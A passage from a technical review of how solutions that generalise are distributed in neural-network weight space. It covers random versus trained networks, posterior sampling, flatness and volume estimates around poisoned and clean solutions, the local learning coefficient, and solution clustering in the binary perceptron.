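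Gradient descent's advantage over random solutions, measured as the ratio of their error rates, grew with the training set on MNIST, from 1.7 to 2.2 in the base network and from 1.7 to 2.1 in the wider one. In the deeper network, it fell from 1.6 to 1.4 and then rose to 1.9. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell steadily in all three architectures. When random solutions were compared with small-batch SGD instead, the ratio fell in the base network even on MNIST, from 1.6 to 1.4. However, part of this apparent progress of random solutions comes from SGD being less accurate than gradient descent, with 81.7% against 88.5% at 600 images.

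The gap in points was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all twelve comparisons, but it didn't always shrink steadily. In the deeper network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The advantage of SGD also rose between 300 and 600 images in three cases: from 6.5 to 7.1 points in the same network, and on Fashion-MNIST from 7.3 to 8.4 in the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 in the deeper one. These increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often four points or more, so they may be noise.

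In all six combinations of dataset and architecture, both gradient descent and SGD did better with 300 images than the typical random solution did with 600. In this range, using either optimiser instead of random sampling therefore helped more than doubling the training set. We can't tell from these results whether this would hold with the full 60,000 images.

The density curves became narrower as the training set grew, so more of the solutions had nearly the same test accuracy. This agrees with the exhaustive-learning rule. However, Pakman and colleagues estimated the density only in a ten-point window around the peak. On MNIST, the test accuracy of the base network trained by gradient descent was always above this window. The curves therefore show that such networks are atypical, but not how small a share of the solutions they make up.

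The walkers also visited only networks with at most five training errors. If two groups of solutions are connected only through networks with more errors, a walker in one group can't reach the other except through an exchange. Pakman and colleagues repeated one estimate four times to show how much it varies, but runs with the same restrictions could all miss the same group.

Training-set size may explain part of the disagreement between the earlier studies, but it can't explain all of it. Zhang's spiral task had 40 training points, about as few as Peleg and Hein used, and the typical low-loss network still did better than the trained ones. Forty points cover a two-dimensional spiral far better than 32 photographs cover the possible images of two classes, though. The limit on the weights and the comparison at equal loss may also matter.

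### Sampling the posterior of image networks

Bayesian statistics offers a way to draw random networks that fit a full image dataset. The posterior is a probability distribution over weights that combines the weight prior $p(w)$ with the probability that the network gives to the training labels:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto p(w)\,e^{-nL(w)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average cross-entropy. Guess and check follows an all-or-nothing version of this formula, in which a network with even one training error has probability zero. In the usual version, such networks only lose some of their weight, and they can still dominate through sheer volume. Suppose that networks which give three training labels a probability of 1% each have $10^{10}$ times the volume of networks that fit everything. The formula reduces their weight by a factor of a million, so they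 remain 10,000 times as likely. A sample from the posterior need not be a solution, then.

In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) observed this in practice when they sampled ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10. The ordinary posterior gave networks with low confidence in their answers, whatever the spread of the prior. Data augmentation is part of the cause in such experiments, because it adds altered copies of the training images in a way that makes the formula undercount the data.

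Researchers can get a closer fit by raising the whole posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature below 1. Lower temperatures favour networks with lower loss, and Marek and colleagues used them to reach a confidence of 99%. But cooling also multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by $T$, so a colder sample differs in its prior as well as its fit.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used more computation than any other attempt to sample the posterior accurately. Its method was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, follows its path over the posterior landscape in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point. The network was a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without augmentation. Each sample took about 70,000 steps,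 and each step needed the gradient for the whole training set. The full run used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as over 60 million epochs of SGD.

Averaging the predictions of the networks sampled from the posterior gave 89.64% accuracy on test images, compared with 83.44% for a single network trained with SGD. This difference is weak evidence about density, because averaging many networks' predictions usually improves accuracy however the networks were obtained. A fairer comparison is with the average of 50 SGD networks, which reached 88.49%, only about one point lower.

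Density concerns single networks, and Izmailov and colleagues say that single posterior samples are worse than SGD solutions because the samples fit the training data less well. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, all methods had similar accuracy on the ordinary test images. When they added strong noise to the images, a single sample at temperature $T = 1$ classified only about 20% of them correctly, compared with nearly 60% for SGD. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.001$ eliminated this difference.

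The low-temperature result may support the volume hypothesis, or it may arise because cold samplers behave much like optimisers. As the temperature approaches zero, the random part of a sampler's motion disappears, and Marek and colleagues point out that their own sampler becomes SGD with momentum in this limit. If a cold sampler hasn't run long enough for its samples to stop depending on the path it took downhill, it may find the same networks as SGD even if those networks are rare.

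Newer work uses Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla U(w_t) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi_t.$$

Here $U$ is the loss, possibly with a term for the prior, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) sampled networks at different temperatures, using Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 100 binary numbers each. The average test error was lowest at an intermediate temperature, where it was similar to the best that Adam reached, and was higher at very low temperatures. In a run from random weights at the lowest temperature, the test error fell and then rose, as it did with Adam, while at the intermediate temperature it stayed low. Typical networks that fitted the training data slightly imperfectly therefore generalised about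 as well as networks from Adam stopped at the right time, and those with the closest fit generalised less well.

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) gives upper bounds on the test error of sampled networks. In one experiment, a large fully connected network had a training error of at most about 10% on random labels at the lowest temperature. The bound on test error was still above 50%, as it should be, since random labels have no pattern to learn. With true labels, the bound was close to the actual test error. The results also suggest that samples at high temperature, which fit the data less closely, already indicate whether samples at low temperature will generalise.

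All these conclusions about typical networks assume that the sampler has covered the posterior fairly. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed a region with most of the posterior's mass. Their three runs gave similar predictions on most test images but differed greatly in some individual weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared these runs on artificially corrupted images and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8% on some types of corruption, more than chance variation within a run would explain. At least for such images, the runs had not converged to the same distribution.

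Theory doesn't remove this doubt. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains that proofs that Langevin samplers converge to the whole posterior generally rely on conditions that neural networks violate, because their weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) makes sampling up to ten times faster, but still describes separate regions of high probability as a serious obstacle, even in small networks.

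Samplers that use less compute often start from a network that an optimiser has already trained. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024) reached 89.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network of over 73 million weights. The procedure took only 90 epochs, the first 30 of which were ordinary training and weight averaging. The samples may therefore represent the region around a trained network rather than the full set of networks that fit the training data, so their high accuracy is weak evidence about the density of generalising solutions.

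### Conflicting findings on width

The experiments also disagree about whether widening a network makes its typical solution better.

| Study | Training data | Weights | Requirement for a fit | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 40 points on two spirals | Continuous, range shrinks with width | All labels correct | Random solutions get worse |
| Yang and colleagues | Larger sets, four kinds of task | Continuous, range shrinks with width | Low loss | Advantage over trained networks shrinks |
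| Peleg and Hein | Mostly up to 32 images, two classes | Continuous | All labels correct | Random solutions stay about the same |
| Pakman and colleagues | 30 to 600 images, ten classes | Binary | All labels correct | Random solutions usually get better |

Yang and colleagues' finding may not conflict with the others, because it concerns the difference between random and trained networks. Peleg and Hein found that SGD solutions improved with width while random solutions didn't, which would shrink any advantage of random solutions. The change of optimiser could also contribute, if Adam performed better than SGD.

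When Pakman and colleagues doubled the hidden layer from 64 to 128 units, the accuracy of the typical solution rose by 2.1 to 2.4 points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it rose by 1.7 points with 30 images and 0.8 with 600, but fell by 0.1 with 300. Since the improvement appears with as few as 30 images, the size of the training set can't by itself explain why Peleg and Hein saw no improvement. The number of classes and the binary weights could both matter. A binary weight can't be zero or close to it, so a small binary network can adjust its output only in coarse steps. Extra units make finer adjustments possible, whereas continuous weights allow them at any width.

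Zhang found the opposite result counterintuitive and left its cause open. The weight prior may explain it. Zhang's limit of $2/\sqrt{W}$ applied to the biases as well as to the connections. A unit in a later layer adds up $W$ inputs, so its total input stays about the same size as the network gets wider, while its single bias shrinks. Without biases, a ReLU network gives the same label to all points in the same direction from the centre. It can't separate two spirals, because a straight line outwards from the centre crosses both. Wider networks with smaller biases may therefore produce the right function less often. The theorem on matrix factorisation also predicts that width makes random solutions worse under a prior scaled to the width, but for a different reason, since its model has no biases.

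Findings on depth also conflict. Deeper networks had better typical solutions in Zhang's experiment but worse ones in Peleg and Hein's. In the binary networks, the extra layer helped slightly with 30 images on both datasets, but lowered performance by about two points with 600. Peleg and Hein had expected more data to favour deep networks under random sampling, but here it favoured the shallower ones.

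## The volume around a single solution

Estimating the density of generalising solutions means covering all of parameter space, which can take weeks of computing even for small networks. Local volume, the size of the region around one trained network, takes much less computing to estimate, and researchers have measured it even for language models. It can't give the density unless we also know how many regions there are, but researchers can use it to test a popular explanation of why training finds solutions that generalise.

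### The argument from flatness

A solution is flat if its weights can move a long way before the training loss rises noticeably. The explanation combines three claims:

- Flat solutions have a large local volume.
- Training tends to end in regions with a large volume.
- Flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones.

If all three are true, training will usually find solutions that generalise, even though it never sees the test data.

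The link between flatness and volume is mostly geometric. A region $k$ times as wide in each of $N$ directions has $k^N$ times the volume. In the 269,722-dimensional parameter space of the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a region 1% wider in every direction has about $10^{1166}$ times the volume. However, a region twice as wide in one direction and 1% narrower in all the others has a volume about $10^{1177}$ times smaller. Volume therefore depends on nearly all the directions, and a measure of flatness that uses only the steepest or the flattest direction can rank two solutions in the opposite order from their volumes.

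Scherlis and Belrose make the claim about training more precise. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with low training loss, they split the odds of ending in one or the other into two factors:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{V(A)}{V(B)} \times \frac{b(A)}{b(B)}.$$

Here $V$ is a region's share of the initialisation distribution, and $b$ is the average factor by which training makes points in that region more likely than at initialisation. The claim is that the ratio of volumes usually matters more than the ratio of $b$ values. If $A$ has $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume of $B$, training ends in $B$ more often only if it favours points in $B$ over points in $A$ by an even larger factor.

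Huang and colleagues trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model. They took this as evidence that the shape of the landscape matters more than the choice of optimiser. SGD may also be biased towards flat solutions because its random batches add noise to each step. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), this noise is stronger along steep directions, which helps SGD escape from sharp regions. But SGD isn't always biased towards flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives an exactly solvable model whose solutions include arbitrarily sharp ones. In this model, SGD finds the flattest solution when the uncertainty in the labels is the same in all directions, but not in general.

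One common argument for why flat solutions should generalise is that they are simpler. If the weights can move without affecting the loss, we can store them with fewer digits, so the network has a shorter description. Another common argument is that moving the weights shifts the boundary between classes, and if the training points are far from this boundary, small shifts don't change their labels. Huang and colleagues plotted the boundaries of two networks trained on the swiss roll. The normal network's boundary stayed far from the training points, while the poisoned network's boundary left many of them on small islands surrounded by the other class.

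The same preference can be harmful when the correct boundary must pass close to the data. Huang and colleagues built a task in which a circle separates red points from blue ones. With a wide gap between the classes, the network found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the circle was still a solution but had become a sharp one, and SGD instead drew irregular boundaries that picked out individual red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones.

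### The same network can be flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that most definitions of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled, which has no effect on generalisation. A ReLU network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $w_1$, applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by $w_2$. The only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1. For positive weights, the squared error is

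$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. Adding 0.1 to the second weight of (1, 1) raises the product to 1.1 and the loss to 0.01, while the same change to (10, 0.1) raises the product to 2 and the loss to 1. The second pair is therefore much sharper by this measure. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling the weights in this way can make the curvature at almost any minimum of a ReLU network as large as we like without changing the function.

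Volume has a different problem, which is that it can be infinite. In the example, the loss is below 0.01 wherever the product of the weights is between 0.9 and 1.1. These points form a curved strip that narrows as one weight grows but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. By this measure, all such minima are equally flat. Dinh and colleagues argue that flatness can't explain generalisation until we specify a parameterisation and a way of measuring distance, but they don't dispute that the well-generalising solutions found in practice tend to be flatter.

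Later work has tried several ways to avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues, scale each random step to the size of the weights it changes. In the example, increasing $w_2$ by 10% raises the loss to 0.01 from either starting point, so the two pairs are equally flat by this measure. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures distance by how much the network's output probabilities change, which doesn't depend on the parameterisation.

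Scherlis and Belrose measure volume under the initialisation distribution, which makes the volume finite, but the density still differs between the two pairs. If both weights are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the density is about $10^{21}$ times as high at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1). A network's local volume therefore depends on the scale of its weights as well as on the function it computes.

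### Measuring a region with random directions

Huang and colleagues estimate the volume around a trained network in four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the training loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance $r$.
3. Repeat this for 3,000 directions.
4. Raise each distance to the power $N$, take the average, and multiply it by the volume of an $N$-dimensional ball of radius 1.

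With $k$ directions and $\omega_N$ for the volume of the ball, the estimate is

$$V \approx \omega_N\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i^N.$$

In two dimensions, this is like estimating the area of an irregular pie from the lengths of a few thin slices. The method counts only points that we can reach from the trained network in a straight line without leaving the low-loss region. It therefore misses the rest of that region, such as most of the curved strip in the two-weight example.

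A more serious problem is that the result is almost always much too low. For example, a region in 1,000 dimensions could be shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 10 along 500 axes and 1 along the other 500. Its volume is $10^{500}$ times that of a unit ball. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the narrow ones limit the distance to the edge, which is typically about 1.41. This gives a volume of only $10^{148}$ unit balls, about 350 orders of magnitude too small. Even the largest result from 3,000 directions will almost certainly be below $10^{200}$.

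The estimate is correct on average, but that average depends on extremely rare directions, lying almost entirely along the wide axes, that no feasible number of samples would find. In practice, the estimate therefore tends to be too low. Because it is never negative and its average is correct, the chance that it is too high by a factor of $10^m$ or more is at most $10^{-m}$, so Scherlis and Belrose treat it as a lower bound.

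The error depends on the region's shape, so it can distort comparisons between regions. A ball with a radius of about 3.16 in 1,000 dimensions has the same volume as the stretched region, and the method measures the ball correctly. Its estimate for the ball would therefore be 350 orders of magnitude larger than its estimate for the stretched region.

Scherlis and Belrose changed the method to measure volume using the Gaussian initialisation distribution, adding up its density along each direction. They also replaced the limit on the loss with a limit on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered network's output probabilities are from the trained network's. Their usual limit is 0.01 nats, which would allow the probabilities of two answers to change from 50% each to about 57% and 43%. This test needs no correct labels, and it also works for networks that haven't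 reached a minimum of the loss.

The third change is to choose flat directions more often and correct for doing so. If we squeeze the stretched region along its wide axes until it is a ball, every direction gives the exact volume. To decide how much to squeeze, Scherlis and Belrose use the record that the Adam optimiser already keeps of the size of each weight's gradients. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they can judge any choice of directions by whether it gives a larger volume estimate. In a network with 4,810 weights, estimating the curvature for each weight separately helped a great deal. They were surprised that the full curvature matrix, which also describes how weights interact, hardly helped.

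### One in 10 to the power 360 million

The improved method gave a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for drawing a close copy of the trained Pythia 31M at random. Scherlis and Belrose compared the models' behaviour on 20 passages of text.

The precision with which training has to set the weights can't fully explain why this number is so small. Spread over about 31 million weights, it comes to a factor of roughly $10^{-12}$ for each, but computers commonly store weights with only about seven significant digits, and rounding them to that precision barely changes a model's output. Training may also have moved many weights into the tails of the initialisation distribution, where the prior density is low, and the estimate may still be much too small. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

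The trend over training may be more informative than any single estimate. The estimated volume of Pythia 31M dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly, whether or not the estimate used the better directions. Scherlis and Belrose had predicted this decline, because a network that has learned more needs a longer description.

### The volumes of poisoned solutions

Huang and colleagues used the original method to compare normal solutions with poisoned ones, which fit the training data but give wrong answers elsewhere. They varied the proportion of poison to produce networks with different test accuracies. On both the swiss roll and the SVHN house numbers, networks with lower test accuracy had smaller volumes around them. On SVHN, the regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. In a network the size of their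 CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, that corresponds to a difference of only about 9% in the width of the region.

Fan and colleagues extended the comparison to 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding about 3% poisoned examples was enough to make the volume noticeably smaller, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs. Scherlis and Belrose confirmed the result for a CIFAR-10 network with 3.4 million weights, using both the original directions and the better ones. The poisoned network had the smaller volume even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks perform alike.

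For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This lasted until about step 30,000, when the loss on the poison images and the loss on other held-out images also diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison at first only slowed learning, so the network had a higher loss on all the data and its volume shrank more slowly. Later it overfitted, and its volume fell below that of the normal network. A large volume can therefore simply mean that a network hasn't learned much yet, so a fair comparison requires networks that fit the training data about equally well.

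Even when the networks fit the training set equally well, a poisoned network must also misclassify many other images, and every extra requirement limits how far the weights can move. The small volume might therefore come from the number of requirements rather than from the labels being wrong. One way to test this is to measure the volume around networks that have also fitted extra examples, but with correct labels.

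### Solutions trained on more data

Fan and colleagues trained networks on sets of different sizes, then measured all their volumes on the same small set. Networks trained on larger sets are also solutions for the small one. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, the swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97. For MNIST, the small set contained 60 images. Each estimate used 500 directions, and they averaged over ten random seeds.

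The networks trained on the small set had by far the largest volumes but generalised worst. Those trained on more data were sharper in the same loss landscape and much more accurate on test images. On MNIST, average test accuracy was 67.5% after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on the full training set. This contradicts the premise that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. It also suggests that poisoned solutions have small volumes partly because they have to fit more examples, although poisoned examples reduced the volume more than the same number of correct ones.

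The argument about class boundaries may explain why the better networks are sharper. A network trained on 60 images can place its boundary as far from them as possible, while one trained on 60,000 has to place it close to where the classes actually meet, which may be near some of those 60 images.

The results gave more support to the premise that training favours large volumes. On the image tasks, networks trained on a given set always had a larger volume, measured on that set, than networks trained on more data. When Fan and colleagues added examples, the regions around the networks trained on less data shrank rapidly or disappeared, because those networks made mistakes on the new examples. Solutions whose volumes had been relatively small then had the largest volumes left. On this account, more data helps because it removes the large regions of solutions that generalise badly.

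Fan and colleagues used the original estimator, which underestimates the volume of stretched regions. If training on more data stretches a region instead of shrinking it, the estimator could mistake the stretching for a smaller volume. They reply that the differences are too large to be numerical error. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random steps away from the small-data networks went further before the loss reached the limit than steps away from those trained on more data. This held for the shortest, average and longest distances, and the ranking was the same with 50 directions as with 500. The small-data networks are therefore very likely flatter in typical directions, but these results are weaker evidence about volume, which also depends on rare wide directions.

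Flatness also seems to be a useful guide to generalisation among the solutions that different optimisers find on one dataset, but not among all the solutions for that dataset. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a version of gradient descent that reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. On the same training data, SAM found solutions with larger volumes and slightly better test accuracy than the standard optimiser. Smaller batches on MNIST had the same two effects.

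On the image tasks, Fan and colleagues also found a regular relationship between the amount of data and the volume of the solution that training finds. The longest distance a random step could go before the loss reached the limit followed a power law,

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is negative. It held over three orders of magnitude.

| Data and network | $\alpha$ | Test accuracy with all training data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data |
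|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 75.5% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 88.2% | 63.9% |

For the fully connected MNIST network, ten times as much data shortens the distance by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, its volume falls by roughly 43,000 orders of magnitude. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network generalised better and its volume shrank more slowly. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network generalises well from little data, the small dataset's landscape already resembles that of the full data. The exponents depend on the method. When they lowered the loss limit from 0.1 to 0.01, the exponent for the fully connected MNIST network changed from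 −0.18 to −0.26.

Volumes can grow as data is added, because the limit applies to the average loss, and easy new examples can lower that average. Fan and colleagues found one such case when they trained a network on data in which some classes were more common than others. The volume grew as they went from a small balanced set to the full unbalanced one. In almost all other experiments, the volume shrank as data was added.

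The swiss roll and modular arithmetic tasks did not follow the pattern of the image tasks. With enough data, the regions around networks trained on a given set sometimes had smaller volumes than those around networks trained on more data, and the volumes showed no sign of a power law. This goes against the claim that training ends in the largest individual regions. Many such small regions could still have a large total volume, but Fan and colleagues did not count them. They note that the differences in volume were small compared with the variation between random seeds.

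Modular arithmetic gave another counterexample to the idea that flatness means good generalisation. A network trained on about a third of the data grokked. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, its training loss hardly changed, but its test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume around the solution fell steadily. Earlier work had found that networks trained on such tasks learn simple solutions that exploit the problem's cyclic structure. A solution can therefore be both simple and sharp, which weakens the argument that flat solutions generalise because they have short descriptions.

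### How fast the volume shrinks

All these volumes depend on an arbitrary limit, such as a loss of 0.1. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function, studies instead how fast the volume shrinks as the limit is tightened. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume near a solution in which the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above its minimum, then for small $\varepsilon$

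$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly.

If a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the loss stays below $\varepsilon$ for weights between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller makes this interval $100^{1/2} = 10$ times shorter, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval becomes only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times shorter, so the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If the loss is quadratic in all $N$ directions, the LLC is $N/2$, and solutions where the loss is flatter than quadratic in some directions have lower values.

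The LLC also avoids the rescaling objection. In the two-weight ReLU network, the loss has very different curvatures at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But near both points, the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so both have an LLC of 1/2. More generally, a smooth and reversible change of parameterisation leaves the LLC unchanged.

In Bayesian statistics, the LLC helps determine which solutions are most probable. With $n$ training examples, the posterior probability of a region with loss $L$ and LLC $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. If two regions have the same loss but LLCs of 10 and 12, then with 10,000 examples the first is about $10^8$ times as probable, ignoring constant factors. This result applies to random draws from the posterior. Whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open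 question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to modular addition. They derived formulas for the LLC in small networks that square the input to each hidden unit, and concluded that during grokking the network moves from a region with a higher LLC, where it memorises, to one with a lower LLC, where it generalises. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that the volume shrinks during grokking.

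However, a lower LLC doesn't always mean a larger volume, because the volume also depends on the constant $c$. Suppose one region has volume $\varepsilon^{10}$ and another has volume $10^{-30}\varepsilon^{5}$. The second has the lower LLC, but it is $10^{20}$ times smaller when the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and it is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-6}$. Fan and colleagues used a fixed limit of 0.01 for modular arithmetic, so both findings could be correct. The networks and losses also differed.

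Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling weights near the trained network's and measuring how much higher the loss is, on average, than at the trained weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The estimated LLC rose during training, which fits the falling local volume that Scherlis and Belrose measured in Pythia 31M.

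Urdshals and colleagues checked their LLC estimates against how precisely a model's weights need to be stored. They rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Models with higher LLC estimates needed more values, as the theory predicts. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although they left some checkpoints out of the fit. They warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true LLCs.

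Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer measuring the region in which the model behaves the same. When they kept the sampler close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, its results reflected only the prior.

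Ji and colleagues therefore set explicit limits on how much the predictions could change, including a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. Using a task in which the model had to close nested brackets, they examined each of its 144 components separately at 154 points in training. Within these limits, the loss was almost exactly bowl-shaped. In the cases they checked, departures from this shape typically changed the estimated LLC by about 0.03%. Scherlis and Belrose had similarly found that the estimated volume in Pythia 31M shrank at about the rate expected for a simple bowl.

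The estimate, which is roughly half the number of directions steep enough to matter, also kept growing as Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold for steepness. The curvatures formed a continuous range, with no gap between the directions the model uses and those it doesn't. At scales where the model's behaviour stays the same, its LLC estimate is therefore mostly another measure of curvature, and its value depends on the chosen scale.

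## Isolated, clustered and connected solutions

Density and local volume don't show where solutions lie relative to one another. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and $2^{100}$ of its $2^{1000}$ weight settings are solutions. The solutions might be so scattered that any two differ in hundreds of weights, or they might form a single cluster in which 900 weights are fixed and the other 100 vary freely. Guess and check needs about $2^{900}$ draws in either case. A search that changes a few weights at a time may do much better with the cluster, because it doesn't have to determine the 100 free weights and can keep changing them without losing its fit. But the loss must also fall on the way to the cluster for the search to reach it.

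### The binary perceptron

Researchers can calculate much of this for the binary perceptron, a single unit with $N$ weights of −1 or 1. Its inputs are also −1 or 1, and it answers 1 if their weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. With $n$ training examples, the important quantity is the ratio of examples to weights,

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{N}.$$

Suppose the inputs and labels are random. Any weight setting gets each example right with probability one half, so on average $2^N \times 2^{-\alpha N} = 2^{(1-\alpha)N}$ settings fit all the examples. When $\alpha$ is above 1, this average is close to zero and there are almost certainly no solutions. The actual limit on $\alpha$ is lower, because a few unusual training sets with very many solutions raise the average.

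In 1989, the physicists Krauth and Mézard predicted that solutions exist up to $\alpha \approx 0.833$. Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that solutions exist below this value, and Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that none exist above it. Both proofs depended on numerical conditions that nobody had fully checked. Shmalo verified the remaining conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026), completing the proof.

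### Why typical solutions are isolated

Physicists also predicted that a typical solution has no other solution near it. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved this for every positive $\alpha$. In a large perceptron, all but a vanishing fraction of the solutions differ from every other solution in the signs of more than $\delta N$ weights, where $\delta$ is a positive constant that depends on $\alpha$.

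A solution with 10,001 weights that fits 4,000 examples shows why. The sums are typically about 100 away from zero, and flipping one weight changes each sum by 2. An example becomes misclassified only if its sum was as close to zero as possible, which is true of about 1.6% of examples, and the flip moves the sum the wrong way, which happens half the time. A flip therefore causes 32 of the 4,000 examples to be misclassified on average, and the chance that it causes none to be is about $e^{-32}$, or $10^{-14}$. The chance that at least one of the 10,001 possible flips leads to another solution is only about one in ten billion. This estimate assumes that the examples are random apart from the fact that the solution fits them.

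Flipping $k$ weights changes each sum by about $2\sqrt{k}$, and the new setting fits all the examples with probability roughly $e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$, for some constant $c$. While $k$ is a small fraction of $N$, there are too few ways to choose the $k$ weights to offset this low probability.

For random labels, a rigorous proof is harder because the number of solutions varies greatly between training sets. Gong and Li avoid this problem by drawing the number of examples from a Poisson distribution. The numbers of examples that rule out different groups of weight settings are then independent, and the proof does not need the total number of solutions.

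### Dense clusters

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, point to four practical algorithms that find solutions for random labels up to an $\alpha$ between 0.69 and 0.75. The algorithms' running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem, although we might expect every fast search to fail if nearly all solutions are isolated.

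Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution returned by such an algorithm and flipped one weight at a time, accepting only flips that led to another solution. This random walk travelled a distance proportional to $N$, which would be impossible from an isolated solution, so the practical algorithms had found large connected clusters.

To study these clusters mathematically, Baldassi and colleagues defined the local entropy of a solution $W$,

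$$S(W,d) = \frac{1}{N}\log \mathcal{N}(W,d),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(W,d)$ is the number of solutions that differ from $W$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. If the local entropy is positive at small $d$, the number of nearby solutions grows exponentially with $N$. An isolated solution has no such neighbours at all. The upper limit is the number of weight settings at that distance. With 1,000 weights, for example, about $10^{85}$ settings differ from a given one in exactly 50.

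Averaging over all solutions would hide the clusters, because isolated solutions are far more numerous. Baldassi and colleagues therefore gave each solution a weight of $\mathcal{N}(W,d)^y$, which favours solutions with many neighbours when $y$ is large. Suppose there are a million isolated solutions and one cluster of 1,000 solutions that are all close together, and each solution counts as its own neighbour. The cluster gets 0.1% of the total weight when $y = 0$, half when $y = 1$, and 99.9% when $y = 2$.

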